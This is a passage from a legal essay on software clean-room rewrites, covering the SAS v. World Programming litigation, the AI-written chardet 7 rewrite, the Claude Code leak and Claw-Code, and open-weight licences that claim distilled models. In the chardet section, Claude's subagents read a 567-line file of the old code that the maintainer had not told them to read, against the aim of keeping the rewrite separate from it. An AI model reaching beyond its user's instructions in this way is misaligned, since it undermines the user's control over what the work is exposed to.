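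SAS's licence was the kind that worried Dyk, because customers could only click "Yes" or "No". Under the majority's approach, an American customer who clicks "Yes" can lose a freedom that a European customer keeps regardless of the licence's terms.

### Damages instead of a ban on sales

The jury put SAS's loss from the breach at $26,376,635. It also found that World Programming had fraudulently induced SAS to provide the software and had violated North Carolina's statute on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The statute triples damages, and SAS chose this over $3 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to $79,129,905.

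SAS also wanted an order to stop World Programming from selling or licensing WPS for use in the United States. Judge Faber refused in June 2016 (*SAS Institute Inc. v. World Programming Limited*), and the Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal in October 2017.

A court may grant an injunction only if money cannot compensate for the harm, and SAS had already asked for and won money for future losses. Its expert had estimated its lost profits before the trial at about $13.5 million, so more than $12 million of the jury's original award covered later losses. WPS was World Programming's only product, so a ban would probably have ruined the company and made it less able to pay SAS. Innocent customers would also have had to replace their software.

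SAS told the Fourth Circuit that the only further relief it wanted on its copyright claim was the same injunction. SAS would not have received it even if it had won the claim, so the court declared the claim moot and set aside the trial court's ruling against SAS without deciding whether that ruling was correct.

### The copyright claim in Texas

SAS brought the copyright claim again in Texas in July 2018. It argued that WPS copied the vocabulary and syntax that users type, which it called "Input Formats", and the design of the resulting tables and charts, which it called "Output Designs". It did not allege that World Programming had copied any code.

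The trial judge held a special hearing to separate the protected parts of SAS's system from the rest, using the abstraction–filtration–comparison test from *Altai*. SAS's copyright registrations met its initial burden. World Programming then showed that a 1976 version of the system was in the public domain and shared many of the disputed formats with the current one. It also argued that other elements were unprotected, including mathematical methods, ordinary graphs and tables, and a language that anyone could use. The judge asked SAS to identify what remained protected. SAS insisted that its system was creative, but neither the company nor its expert filtered out any unprotected elements, and the judge dismissed the case.

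In the Federal Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), two of the three judges upheld the dismissal. They held that neither registering a copyright nor pointing to other designs SAS might have chosen shows that every part of a program is protected. IPWatchdog's *Newman Dissents from CAFC View that SAS Failed to Show Copyrightability* (2023) quotes Judge Newman's dissent, which called the ruling a "far-reaching change" that departed from established practice. She also faulted the trial judge for not considering whether SAS's selection and arrangement of elements was protected. The majority replied that SAS had offered no evidence on that either.

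The American decision helps makers of clones less than the European one. The Court of Justice held that a program's functions are not expression, whereas the Federal Circuit held only that SAS had failed to identify anything protected. Another plaintiff might list the specific elements it claims and persuade an American court that some of them are expression.

### Collecting the judgment

SAS had a $79 million judgment against World Programming, a company based in England. It asked the English High Court to enforce only the compensatory part, about $26 million, and the court refused in December 2018. The law firm Collyer Bristow (2019) attributes the refusal mainly to issue estoppel or abuse of process, doctrines that stop a party from reopening a dispute it has already lost. An English statute also bars courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages. The High Court ordered SAS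 to repay the non-compensatory part of any money it had collected.

Judge Wilkinson (2020), in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*, described the effect of that order. World Programming could recover two-thirds of whatever it paid, so SAS would have to collect the full $79 million to keep $26 million. A California court had assigned SAS the payments that certain customers outside Britain owed World Programming, and SAS was seeking a broader order there. An English judge told SAS to stop, under threat of fines and imprisonment for its staff. SAS had collected $623,886 under the California order in the previous three months. In the next two months it collected less than $40,000, while World Programming took in almost $600,000 and kept it. The trial court in North Carolina calculated that at the existing rate World Programming would need 36 years to pay.

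That court then barred World Programming from licensing WPS to any new customer for use in the United States until it paid the debt. Existing customers could keep using WPS. The Fourth Circuit upheld the order in March 2020, although it had refused a broader ban less than three years earlier. Wilkinson said the court had expected World Programming to put some of its revenue towards the debt, but the company had instead tried to avoid paying at every opportunity.

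In May 2020 the English Court of Appeal granted a narrower injunction that protected assets in England and Wales from American enforcement, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Anti-enforcement injunction granted in part to prevent proceedings in California* (2020). By then SAS had recovered $8.2 million (O'Neill, 2020). Both sides took the dispute to the UK Supreme Court but later withdrew by agreement, according to the court's *World Programming Ltd (Respondent/Cross-Appellant) v SAS Institute Inc (Appellant/Cross-Respondent)*.

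The American software company Altair (2021) announced in December 2021 that it had bought World Programming. It then paid off the judgment, and the North Carolina court lifted the ban on new customers on March 3, 2022, according to Altair (2022). SAS's licence had cost World Programming a great deal of money, and the company could not sell WPS to new American customers for about three years because it had not paid the judgment. But existing customers could use WPS throughout, and Altair could sell it to anyone once the ban was lifted.

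### If World Programming had never held a licence

If World Programming had never taken a licence, SAS would have had no claim for breach of contract or for fraud in obtaining the software, and the whole American award depended on those claims. SAS would have been left with copyright, and no court found that WPS infringed its copyright in the program. A clean room would not have protected World Programming in the same way, because the team writing the specification would have broken the licence as soon as it started studying the Learning Edition.

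The harder question is whether World Programming could have built as good a product without the licensed copies. It could have read the manuals, but it used the Learning Edition to learn things that were not in them. SAS called a computer scientist, James Storer, to testify about whether and when the company could have developed WPS without those copies. If World Programming would have finished two years later, for example, SAS could argue that the breach had deprived it of two years of sales without competition from WPS. If World Programming could not have matched the outputs at all, the licence had protected something that copyright did not.

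World Programming could also have asked people who used both programs to report differences. If their SAS licences forbade this, SAS could have sued them for breach and accused World Programming of inducing the breach. SAS brought a claim for interference with contract in the North Carolina case, but lost it before trial.

World Programming would have been worse off in Europe if it had given up the licence. The directive gives the right to observe, study and test a program only to someone entitled to use a copy. A company without that entitlement could still work from the manuals, but it could not rely on the directive to run the program, and running an unauthorised copy could infringe. World Programming had a legal right to study the software in England because of the same licence that exposed it to damages in North Carolina.

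It is uncertain how far that right would help somebody rebuild an AI model. A person who downloads an open-weight model has a copy, but the weights may not count as a computer program under the directive. A customer who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers has no copy, and would have to persuade a court that the right to study a program extends to studying the answers from a remote service.

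## The chardet rewrite and other AI-written replacements

World Programming spent years matching SAS's software. In 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains the popular software chardet in his spare time, replaced it in five days with code written by Anthropic's AI model Claude, and released the new version under a different licence. The original author objected. Claude had very likely been trained on the old code before it wrote the new code, a problem that Compaq and Phoenix had been able to avoid.

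### A library changes its licence

Chardet is a Python library (code that other programs call on) that detects which character encoding a text uses. Developers download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim wrote the first version in 2006 by translating code from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He released it under the LGPL, a *copyleft* licence, which lets anyone use and change the code but requires people who distribute a changed version to offer it under the same licence. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Blanchard took over chardet the following year.

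The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, which comes with the language and includes only code under more permissive licences. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard recalls that he had wanted to fix this for a decade. The old design had also become slow. On March 2, 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a "ground-up" rewrite that ran up to 41 times faster than the previous version. He released it under the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice.

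Two days later Pilgrim reappeared with a complaint titled "No right to relicense this project", which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim argued that it did not matter whether 7.0.0 was a complete rewrite, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and had not used a clean room. He said that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no further rights.

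### What Claude received and what it read

Blanchard started with a list of requirements he had typed on his phone. The new version had to accept the same commands as the old one, keep the name, run fast and contain no LGPL code. He turned these into a design document with Claude's help, opened an empty repository, and told Claude not to look at the existing chardet. He wrote in his first reply to Pilgrim that the work had begun without access to the old source tree.

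The session logs, which he later published, show that Claude read some of the old files. On the first day, he blocked one of Claude's subagents (helpers that the model starts for part of a job) when it tried to open his copy of the old code. But he told Claude to consult three old files for a classification of encodings by era, a list of which languages use which encodings, and some methods of preparing training text. Claude also read some of the old command definitions so that it could compare the versions' speed.

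The most serious exposure came on February 27, when Claude's subagents read all 567 lines of the file that coordinated detection in version 6.0.0. They were checking how some old settings behaved, and Blanchard had not instructed them to read the file. He calls this exactly the kind of exposure he was trying to avoid. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, so it could have used what they read only in the code for compatibility with older versions.

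Blanchard also points out that he wrote most of what Claude read, and he may license his own code however he likes. Git, which records changes to the project, lists him as the author of 510 of the 567 lines, but that figure may overstate his share. Git attributes a line to the last person who changed it, so a line that Pilgrim wrote and Blanchard later reformatted can count as Blanchard's.

### Measuring the similarity

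Blanchard conceded that he had not run a true clean room, and offered to prove the new code's independence by measuring its similarity to the old. His main tool was JPlag, which universities use to detect plagiarised coursework. JPlag ignores layout and variable names. It reduces each program to a sequence of tokens representing elements such as assignments and loops, then looks for long runs of tokens that two programs share. It calculates what share of each program's tokens fall in these runs. The "maximum" score is the larger of the two shares, usually the shorter program's, and the "average" score is the share for both programs combined.

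In his reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard gave a maximum similarity of 1.29% between 7.0.0 and the previous release. His later account gives 1.30%, so the often repeated "under 1.3%" is correct to within rounding. JPlag found three matches, totalling 47 tokens: two unrelated blocks of import statements, two routine set-ups for command-line options, and a list of language codes that JPlag wrongly parsed as a series of variables.

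The average was only 0.04%, but it would have been low even if Claude had copied a great deal, because version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, mostly generated tables, and 7.0.0 has about 4,000. The average between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.3%, although the detection code had carried over unchanged and Blanchard accepts that 6.0.0 was still a derivative work. The maximum for that pair was 80%.

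Another tool, Copydetect, compares individual files and produced higher scores. The highest was 59%, for a three-line file of a kind found in almost any Python package. A match of about 10% between the new detector file and the old coordinating file is more interesting. Both files count null bytes to recognise certain encodings and contain a table of encodings that can substitute for each other. Blanchard thinks the task itself would lead any programmer to these features.

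Neither tool can rule out copying of a program's structure. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, imagines an AI model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity score would be low, but most people would still call the result a derivative work. A court applying the *Altai* test would also look at structure as well as lines of code.

Blanchard answers that the structure is new. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score as it read the text. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through twelve stages that each either settle the answer or narrow the list of candidates. He also compared the new version with detectors from Google, Mozilla and IBM and found that they relied on many of the same techniques. Like NEC's use of an outside engineer, this comparison suggests that the task explains the similarities,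 although IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet.

The developers of charset-normalizer, a rival library, complain that two of their ideas appear in chardet 7 without acknowledgement, one of them with the same algorithm and threshold. If they are right, the rewrite may draw on programs other than chardet. They would still need to identify copied expression, not just ideas, to have a copyright claim.

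### Exposure or surviving expression

Pilgrim's argument shows that Blanchard had access to the original code, which Blanchard admits. But as in *Altai*, access does not prove infringement if the new program copies too little protected expression.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, made a similar point in late March in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces. He saw no basis for requiring 7.0.0 to carry the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression from the earlier versions in the new one, or offered another workable theory of how Blanchard had violated the licence. He added that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself. The open-source lawyer Meeker thinks Fontana's copyright analysis is probably right, as she writes in *The Chardet Controversy*.

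A post on the blog The Build sides with Pilgrim and argues that using Claude gave Blanchard no right to relicense the codebase. That is true of the old versions, but the argument assumes that 7.0.0 belongs to the same codebase, which the two sides dispute. The LGPL gives permission to copy and modify code, on conditions. A programmer who does neither doesn't need the permission and so doesn't have to meet the conditions. The LGPL also contains nothing like the ban on reverse engineering that SAS enforced against World Programming.

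Blanchard's exposure to the old code would still hurt him in court. If someone found a distinctive piece of its structure in 7.0.0, he would have trouble arguing that it was a coincidence, because he had worked on chardet for more than a decade.

Much of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the name chardet, which he did so that existing users would get the faster version automatically. Critics argued, for example in ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, that independent code deserves its own identity and that the value lay in the trust attached to the old name. Meeker treats this as a trademark matter and suspects that Blanchard may effectively control the name after so many years. The name has no bearing on whether he copied Pilgrim's code.

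The rewrite is still the current version of chardet. Blanchard switched from the MIT licence to the even more permissive 0BSD on March 24, according to chardet's *Changelog*, and released version 7.6.0 on August 14. No court has ruled on the dispute. The legal scholar Guadamuz (2026) surveyed AI-assisted rewrites in *Recreating Adobe* in October, and was still only expecting litigation.

### The Claude Code leak and MALUS

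On March 31, 2026, four weeks after Pilgrim's complaint, Anthropic accidentally exposed the full source code of Claude Code, the program through which developers use Claude to write software. A file included in a release led to the code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. A spokesperson blamed human error in packaging, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, the main website for sharing software.

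Anthropic responded by sending GitHub a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing copies without going to court first. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that GitHub temporarily disabled about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

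Meanwhile the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite the core of Anthropic's Claude Code from TypeScript into Python overnight. The creators of the new program, called Claw-Code, maintain that it contains no proprietary Anthropic files, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April.

Claw-Code is easier to challenge on copyright grounds than chardet 7. In the notes to claw-code, Jin called it a clean-room rewrite but also described a single session that went from reading the original's structure to producing working Python. No barrier separated the reading from the writing, and the stated aim was to capture the original's "architectural patterns". Some of those patterns will be methods anyone may use, but if a court found protected expression in the arrangement, changing the programming language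 would not remove it. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is likely to be a derivative work.

Jin would also have trouble relying on the reverse-engineering cases. Atari lost its fair use defence because it had no authorised copy of Nintendo's code, and Jin worked from a leak. American trade secret law can apply to people who use a secret knowing that it reached them by mistake, although Anthropic might struggle to show that anything in such a widely copied program was still secret.

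The leak did not include Claude's weights. Someone who runs Claw-Code still needs a model, whether from Anthropic or another developer. A coding agent can write a program from a description, but it can't write a capable model's weights that way, because those come from training. Rewriting therefore threatens restrictions on the software around a model much more directly than restrictions on the model itself.

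Dylan Ayrey, the founder of a security company, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations, proposed "clean-room-as-a-service" at the open-source conference FOSDEM, according to *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain*. Their website, MALUS, offers to free companies from open-source licences by having AI rebuild any package they choose. The site is satire, though Willison (2026) needed a moment to confirm this. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* found that it nevertheless works as advertised and belongs to a real company that takes customers' money.

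A MALUS customer gets a program and a claim that the program is legally distinct, which a court would have to test package by package. The customer also has to maintain the program. Meeker argues that a rewrite made only to avoid copyleft is usually not worthwhile, because maintaining a separate version costs more than complying with the licence and other people may not trust the rewrite.

Even so, rewriting used to take enough work to deter most people. Altai's partial rewrite took eight programmers about six months. The programmer Ronacher observes that copyleft depends on this difficulty as well as on copyright, and he has begun rewriting a copyleft library himself. Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers, responded with stricter terms. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), it began moving its code from the MIT licence to the GPL, a copyleft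 licence, in November 2026 after finding that someone had used AI to launder a licence. Even the GPL gives Asahi no claim against a rewrite that contains none of its code's protected expression.

### When the model has learned from the original

Phoenix looked for programmers who had never read IBM's manual. A developer using a commercial AI model can't easily do the same, because these models learn to program from enormous collections of public code. The Sedona Conference advises using only AI tools that have not learned from the protected material, but this is hard to do if the original is a popular open-source library.

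To test Claude's exposure to chardet's code, Blanchard asked it to describe the library from memory, without files or web searches. Claude explained how the old detectors fit together and how they broke ties between plausible encodings. It also left out several detectors, got a formula wrong, and made up names for states that had only numbers in the code. The answer was more like an engineer's recollection of code they had once studied than a copy of the source. But Blanchard asked only for a description, and a model that can't recite a whole program may still reproduce a passage from it when writing a similar program.

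Blanchard knew the old code when he wrote the specification, and Claude had learned from it before writing the program, so both sides of his wall had been exposed to it. Meeker suggests that AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the two teams, but that isn't enough if the AI has already learned from the original. Claude can't vouch for its own code either. When Guadamuz asked a later version about its abilities, it answered that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training.

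It is harder to check whether a replacement copies the original's code when the original is closed. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of free applications modelled on seven of Adobe's creative programs, including Photoshop. Guadamuz reports that Thomas made them with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, apparently within weeks of the model's release. The project describes its method as a clean room based on published specifications and observation of Adobe's software, though nobody has tested that claim in court. Adobe keeps its current source code private, so Claude is much less likely to have learned from it than from chardet. But that also means Thomas can't use JPlag to compare his code with Adobe's, whereas anyone can compare the two versions of chardet.

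### Subconscious copying

Copyright law already deals with authors who copy without realising it. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.* (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat the same two short musical phrases in nearly the same pattern. Judge Richard Owen held Harrison liable, although he did not believe that Harrison had copied on purpose. He concluded that Harrison had known the earlier song and had drawn on it subconsciously while looking for a melody that worked.

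Harrison's side argued on appeal that this rule brought copyright too close to patent law, but the Second Circuit disagreed in 1983. The court reasoned that independent creation was still a defence, but that someone who copies a work without remembering it has still copied it, and infringement doesn't require intent.

Much of this reasoning carries over to code from an AI model. Training can supply the earlier exposure, as the radio did for Harrison. Blanchard's instruction not to use LGPL code shows good faith, but good faith would not excuse any copying that occurred. The user's liability is less certain, since the law can't hold Claude liable and many users will never have seen the original. But courts accept that a work can reach a defendant through intermediaries, and a publisher that unknowingly prints a plagiarised manuscript still infringes. By the same reasoning, a user who distributes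 code that Claude has reproduced from its training could infringe without having heard of the source.

Under the rule, copying unconsciously is no excuse, but infringement still requires similarity. Harrison lost because the songs were virtually identical. If chardet 7 contains no protected expression from the earlier versions, neither Claude's training nor Blanchard's memory changes the result.

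A model's exposure may also be easier to investigate than a songwriter's. A court could order the developer to search the model's training data, and an expert could give the model the same specification many times to see whether it keeps producing the same distinctive passages. If it does, the expert would still have to show that the task had not dictated them.

Whether the training itself infringes is a separate question. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit declined to consider one version of it in a suit by anonymous programmers over code that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken from GitHub. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the court upheld the dismissal because the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about what goes into an AI system.

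### Who owns AI-written code

People arguing about chardet often confused whether version 7 infringes Pilgrim's copyright with whether Blanchard holds a copyright in code that Claude wrote. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | A person owns copyright in the new code | Nobody owns copyright in the new code |
|---|---|---|
| **It contains no protected expression from the old code** | Users must follow the new licence | Users may copy it freely |
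| **It contains protected expression from the old code** | Users also need the old owner's permission | Users need the old owner's permission for the parts taken |

American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register an image with his AI system listed as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Code is often harder to classify, because people direct and edit the model's work. Jenkins notes that the U.S. Copyright Office refuses protection when the system, rather than the person, determines the traditional elements of authorship. Blanchard wrote none of the new code by hand, but he designed the program with Claude and reviewed and revised every part of it.

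The charset-normalizer developers argue that if no one owns the copyright in the rewritten chardet code, that alone could undermine its MIT licence. The licence's one real condition, keeping the copyright notice, could become impossible to enforce through copyright. But users would then be free to do even more with the code, and Pilgrim would be no closer to restoring the LGPL. Blanchard moved to 0BSD, which doesn't require a notice, partly to avoid the ownership question. Meeker calls that question a red herring as far as infringement is concerned.

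Copyright ownership matters much more to a company that wants to restrict its code. Anthropic could demand the removal of copies of Claude Code only if it owned a copyright in the program, and Jenkins cites a report that Claude Code had written about 90% of it. Anthropic's engineers may have contributed enough through their design, selection and editing to own much of the result. If they did not, other people could copy the unprotected parts word for word without infringing copyright, and Anthropic would have to rely on its contracts with customers or on any trade secrets that remained after the leak.

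## Open-weight licences that claim derived models

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. Once people can download the weights, the developer has little but the licence to enforce those rules. Several developers have therefore written licences that define a "derivative" broadly enough to include models that contain none of the original weights. These licences require anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same restrictions on the next user. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes a workaround in which contracts allocate what AI systems learn.

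### How three families of licence define a derivative

The responsible AI licences, or RAILs, came first. The research collaboration BigScience wrote one for its language model BLOOM and adapted it in August 2022 into a general licence, OpenRAIL-M. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, followed four days later and used the same definition.

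BigScience (2022) counted three things as derivatives: modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model made by transferring patterns from its weights, activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) or output in order to make the new model perform similarly. The definition expressly includes distillation and training on synthetic data. The third category depends on the purpose of the transfer. It would not cover a fake-image detector that a company trains on Stable Diffusion's pictures, because the company isn't trying to make another image generator.

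People may distribute or host an OpenRAIL-M model and its derivatives under their own terms, but those terms must include the original use restrictions as an enforceable provision. Distributors and hosts must also give recipients a copy of the licence and require their users to comply with the restrictions. These include bans on giving medical advice and on predicting who will commit a crime. BigScience's list also bans impersonating people without consent, which the Stable Diffusion licence does not mention.

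Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover most of its Gemma family of open-weight models, have nearly the same definition and the same duties to pass restrictions on. But Google defined "output" to include whatever a derivative produces, so a model distilled from a fine-tuned Gemma is also a derivative. OpenRAIL-M refers only to the output of "the Model", which leaves such a case in doubt. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the user must delete Gemma and every derivative, including distilled models that contain no Gemma weights.

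Meta's Llama licences refer to derivative works without defining them, and deal with training on outputs separately. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences banned the use of the models' outputs to improve a competing language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and extended a naming rule instead. A developer who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must now start the model's name with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* distinguishes such a model from a derivative work because it might not incorporate Llama at all.

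Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires distributors to supply a copy of the agreement, which incorporates Meta's use policy, but does not require them to write the restrictions into their own contracts. Meta relies instead on a clause stating that anyone who uses any part of Llama accepts the agreement.

| | OpenRAIL-M | Gemma terms | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a derivative | Modifications, works based on the model, and imitations made from its weights or output | Nearly the same, but also covers imitations made from a derivative's output | None |
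| Distilled models | Derivatives, with the same use restrictions | Derivatives, with the same use restrictions | Allowed, if the name starts with "Llama" |
| Passing on use restrictions | The distributor must put them in an enforceable agreement | The distributor must put them in an enforceable agreement | The distributor must supply Meta's agreement |
| What the user deletes on termination | No general termination clause | Gemma and all derivatives | The Llama materials |

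Developers' licences have since diverged. The later *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* kept the distillation wording, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that Stability AI banned people from using Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's output to build any other foundational model. Google still applies its broad definition to older Gemma models but has given Gemma 4 a separate licence. Meta's developer site lists no Llama newer than Llama 4, and the company's later models are called Muse.

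The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has been discussing a draft model licence with the same kind of clause. Moming (2025) discussed the December 2025 version on the Initiative's mailing list, in *Output derivatives clause*. That version classed distilled models as "Derivative Materials". By April 2026, the draft in *Output derivatives clause* had a separate term for them, "Extracted Models".

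### Does copyright cover weights?

The parties to a contract can define "derivative" however they like. If a company accepts the Gemma terms and then distils Gemma, Google can sue for breach without showing that the new model is a derivative work under the Copyright Act. Google needs a property right to sue a company that never accepted the terms. It has published the weights, so it can't rely on trade secret law, and its main option is copyright. American courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights.

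Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think copyright usually doesn't protect a model's weights. Their main argument is that the weights lack a human author, because engineers choose the training data and methods but an automatic process sets each weight. They compare this to the U.S. Copyright Office's position on images generated from prompts. The Office refuses to register these images because it considers a prompt similar to instructions for a commissioned artist, with the system deciding how to carry them out. Engineers may have even less control over a particular weight than a user has over a picture.

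Their second argument is that weights are functional. Because weights specify how to turn an input into an output, section 102(b) may exclude them from copyright as a procedure, even if a human authored them.

A developer could claim instead that the weights embody its training dataset, which copyright might protect as a compilation. Under *Feist*, copyright protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents with some creativity. Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting everything available on the web qualifies, and developers rarely own the individual texts. Even if a dataset did qualify, its owner would have to show that the protected selection survived in the weights. Developers also have a reason not to argue that a model contains its training data, because authors and publishers are making that argument in lawsuits against them.

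A developer's best reply probably begins with machine code, which copyright covers even though a compiler program produces it automatically. Most of the cases that denied protection to functional parts of software involved rivals who copied an interface or a structure and wrote the rest themselves, whereas someone who downloads a model copies all of it. Henderson and Lemley answer the comparison with machine code by arguing that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, while a model's weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

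The developer could then argue that model weights qualify for copyright for the same reason photographs do. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen his costume and arranged the light, even though a camera formed the image. A developer also makes choices, such as which examples to keep, which answers to reward and what tone the model should take. This argument is stronger for a small model whose makers picked every example than for one trained on much of the web. In either case, the developer would have trouble pointing to the weights that express its choices, whereas a viewer can see the photographer's choices in the portrait.

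I think the authorities' reasoning favours Henderson and Lemley's argument for most large models, at least under current American law.

A court could still find enough human choice in a particular model to protect it. A developer has a safer claim to the program that runs the weights, because engineers write it, but a rival can load the same weights with one of many other programs.

### Conditions and promises

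If a developer does own a copyright in its weights, a court must also decide whether the term somebody broke was a condition of the licence or only a promise. The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a group that gave away software for controlling model trains. A company used some of its files in a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required it to keep. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit disagreed. It held that the terms were conditions because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them, so a company that ignored them had no permission to copy and could be liable for infringement.

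The owner's remedies depend on whether the claim is for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Contract damages usually compensate for a loss, and someone who gives software away will struggle to prove one. SAS won millions on a contract claim because it had lost paying customers. For copyright infringement, a court can order the copying to stop and, if the owner registered the work in time, award damages without proof of loss.

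The distribution clauses in OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms look like conditions. OpenRAIL-M uses the words "provided that", and Google allows distribution only "if you meet all of the following conditions". Meta mostly wrote its requirements as things the user "shall" do, which sounds more like a promise.

The bans on harmful uses are harder to enforce through copyright. As Henderson and Lemley note, the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term has some connection to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Giving medical advice is not one of those rights, so a user who ignores a ban on it might only breach a contract. A distributor who drops the restrictions might infringe, because distribution is an exclusive right.

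If copyright does not cover the weights, every licence term is at best a contractual promise, and copyright law may preempt some of those promises. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable, and compare them to the terms in *ML Genius v. Google*, a 2022 Second Circuit case. Genius, a lyrics website, had tried to use a contract to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius did not own, and the court held that copyright law preempted the claim. Courts that follow *ProCD* would be more likely to side with the developer. Bans on uses such as impersonation are more likely to avoid preemption in any court, because they concern deception or safety more than copying.

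### One model in four hands

Suppose company A releases a language model under a licence that uses Gemma's definition of derived models and bans giving medical advice. B downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on nursing textbooks. C trains a smaller model on answers from B's model. D reads the paper in which B explained its method, gathers its own data and trains a model from scratch. B, C and D then sell medical chatbots in the United States.

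| Company | Contract with A | Copyright, if it covers weights | Can A stop the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which fine-tuned | Yes, if B accepted the licence | B adapted protected material | Good claim for breach, but an uncertain remedy |
| C, which distilled | Only if C accepted A's terms | Weak claim, since C has none of the weights | Doubtful, and often no |
| D, which retrained | None | No claim | No, unless A has a patent or another right |

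B is the easiest to hold to the licence. If it clicked "I accept" on A's download page, most American courts would find a contract, and the ban on medical advice is the kind of term most likely to survive preemption. A would still have to prove a loss or persuade a court to grant an injunction. A's position is weaker if B got the weights from a copy that someone else uploaded without the terms. A's definition may cover the model "regardless of the source", as Google's does, but that definition applies to B only if B agreed to it.

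C's obligations depend on how it got the answers. If C downloaded B's weights and accepted their terms, it has made promises to B and perhaps directly to A. If C sent questions to B's website, it may have accepted only B's terms of service. Those terms should include the ban, because Gemma's definition of distribution covers hosted services, but A might need B's help to enforce it. If B left the ban out, A can sue B, but C has broken no promise. C has also promised nothing if it trained on answers that B's customers had posted online.

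Participants in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, made much the same distinction. One argued that a distillation clause could bind someone who downloaded a model with its licence, but not someone who only used it through a programming interface or collected its public outputs. The same person doubted that the clause would deter many people, given the cost of proving that one model came from another.

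D has used only a method, which copyright doesn't protect, and has promised A nothing. The result would probably be the same even if D had once accepted A's licence, because learning a technique from a paper doesn't transfer patterns from a model's weights or output. A could cite the vaguer phrase "works based on" its model, but if that phrase covered D's work, almost any research that followed A's model could produce a derivative. D would be in C's position only if its data included answers from B's model, for example because B had published them with the paper.

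### What happens to the restrictions in practice

Licences with use restrictions are common but far from standard. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1 percent had one that restricts use and 61.5 percent had an ordinary open-source licence.

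*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. Only 21.2 percent referred to a use policy in their documentation, and 61.4 percent had permissive open-source licences. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, but neither the licences nor the documentation mentions it. A user who downloads Qwen under a licence that allows any use would have a good argument that the separate policy isn't binding.

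Neither survey followed restrictions from one model to the next. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. They studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, more than half of which had no licence listed. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, then traced licences from parent models to their descendants. Filling the gaps raised the share of incompatible licence patterns from 34.8 to 36.8 percent. In 19.3 percent of the problem cases, a licence with AI-specific restrictions was followed by one without them. The most common problem was a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use.

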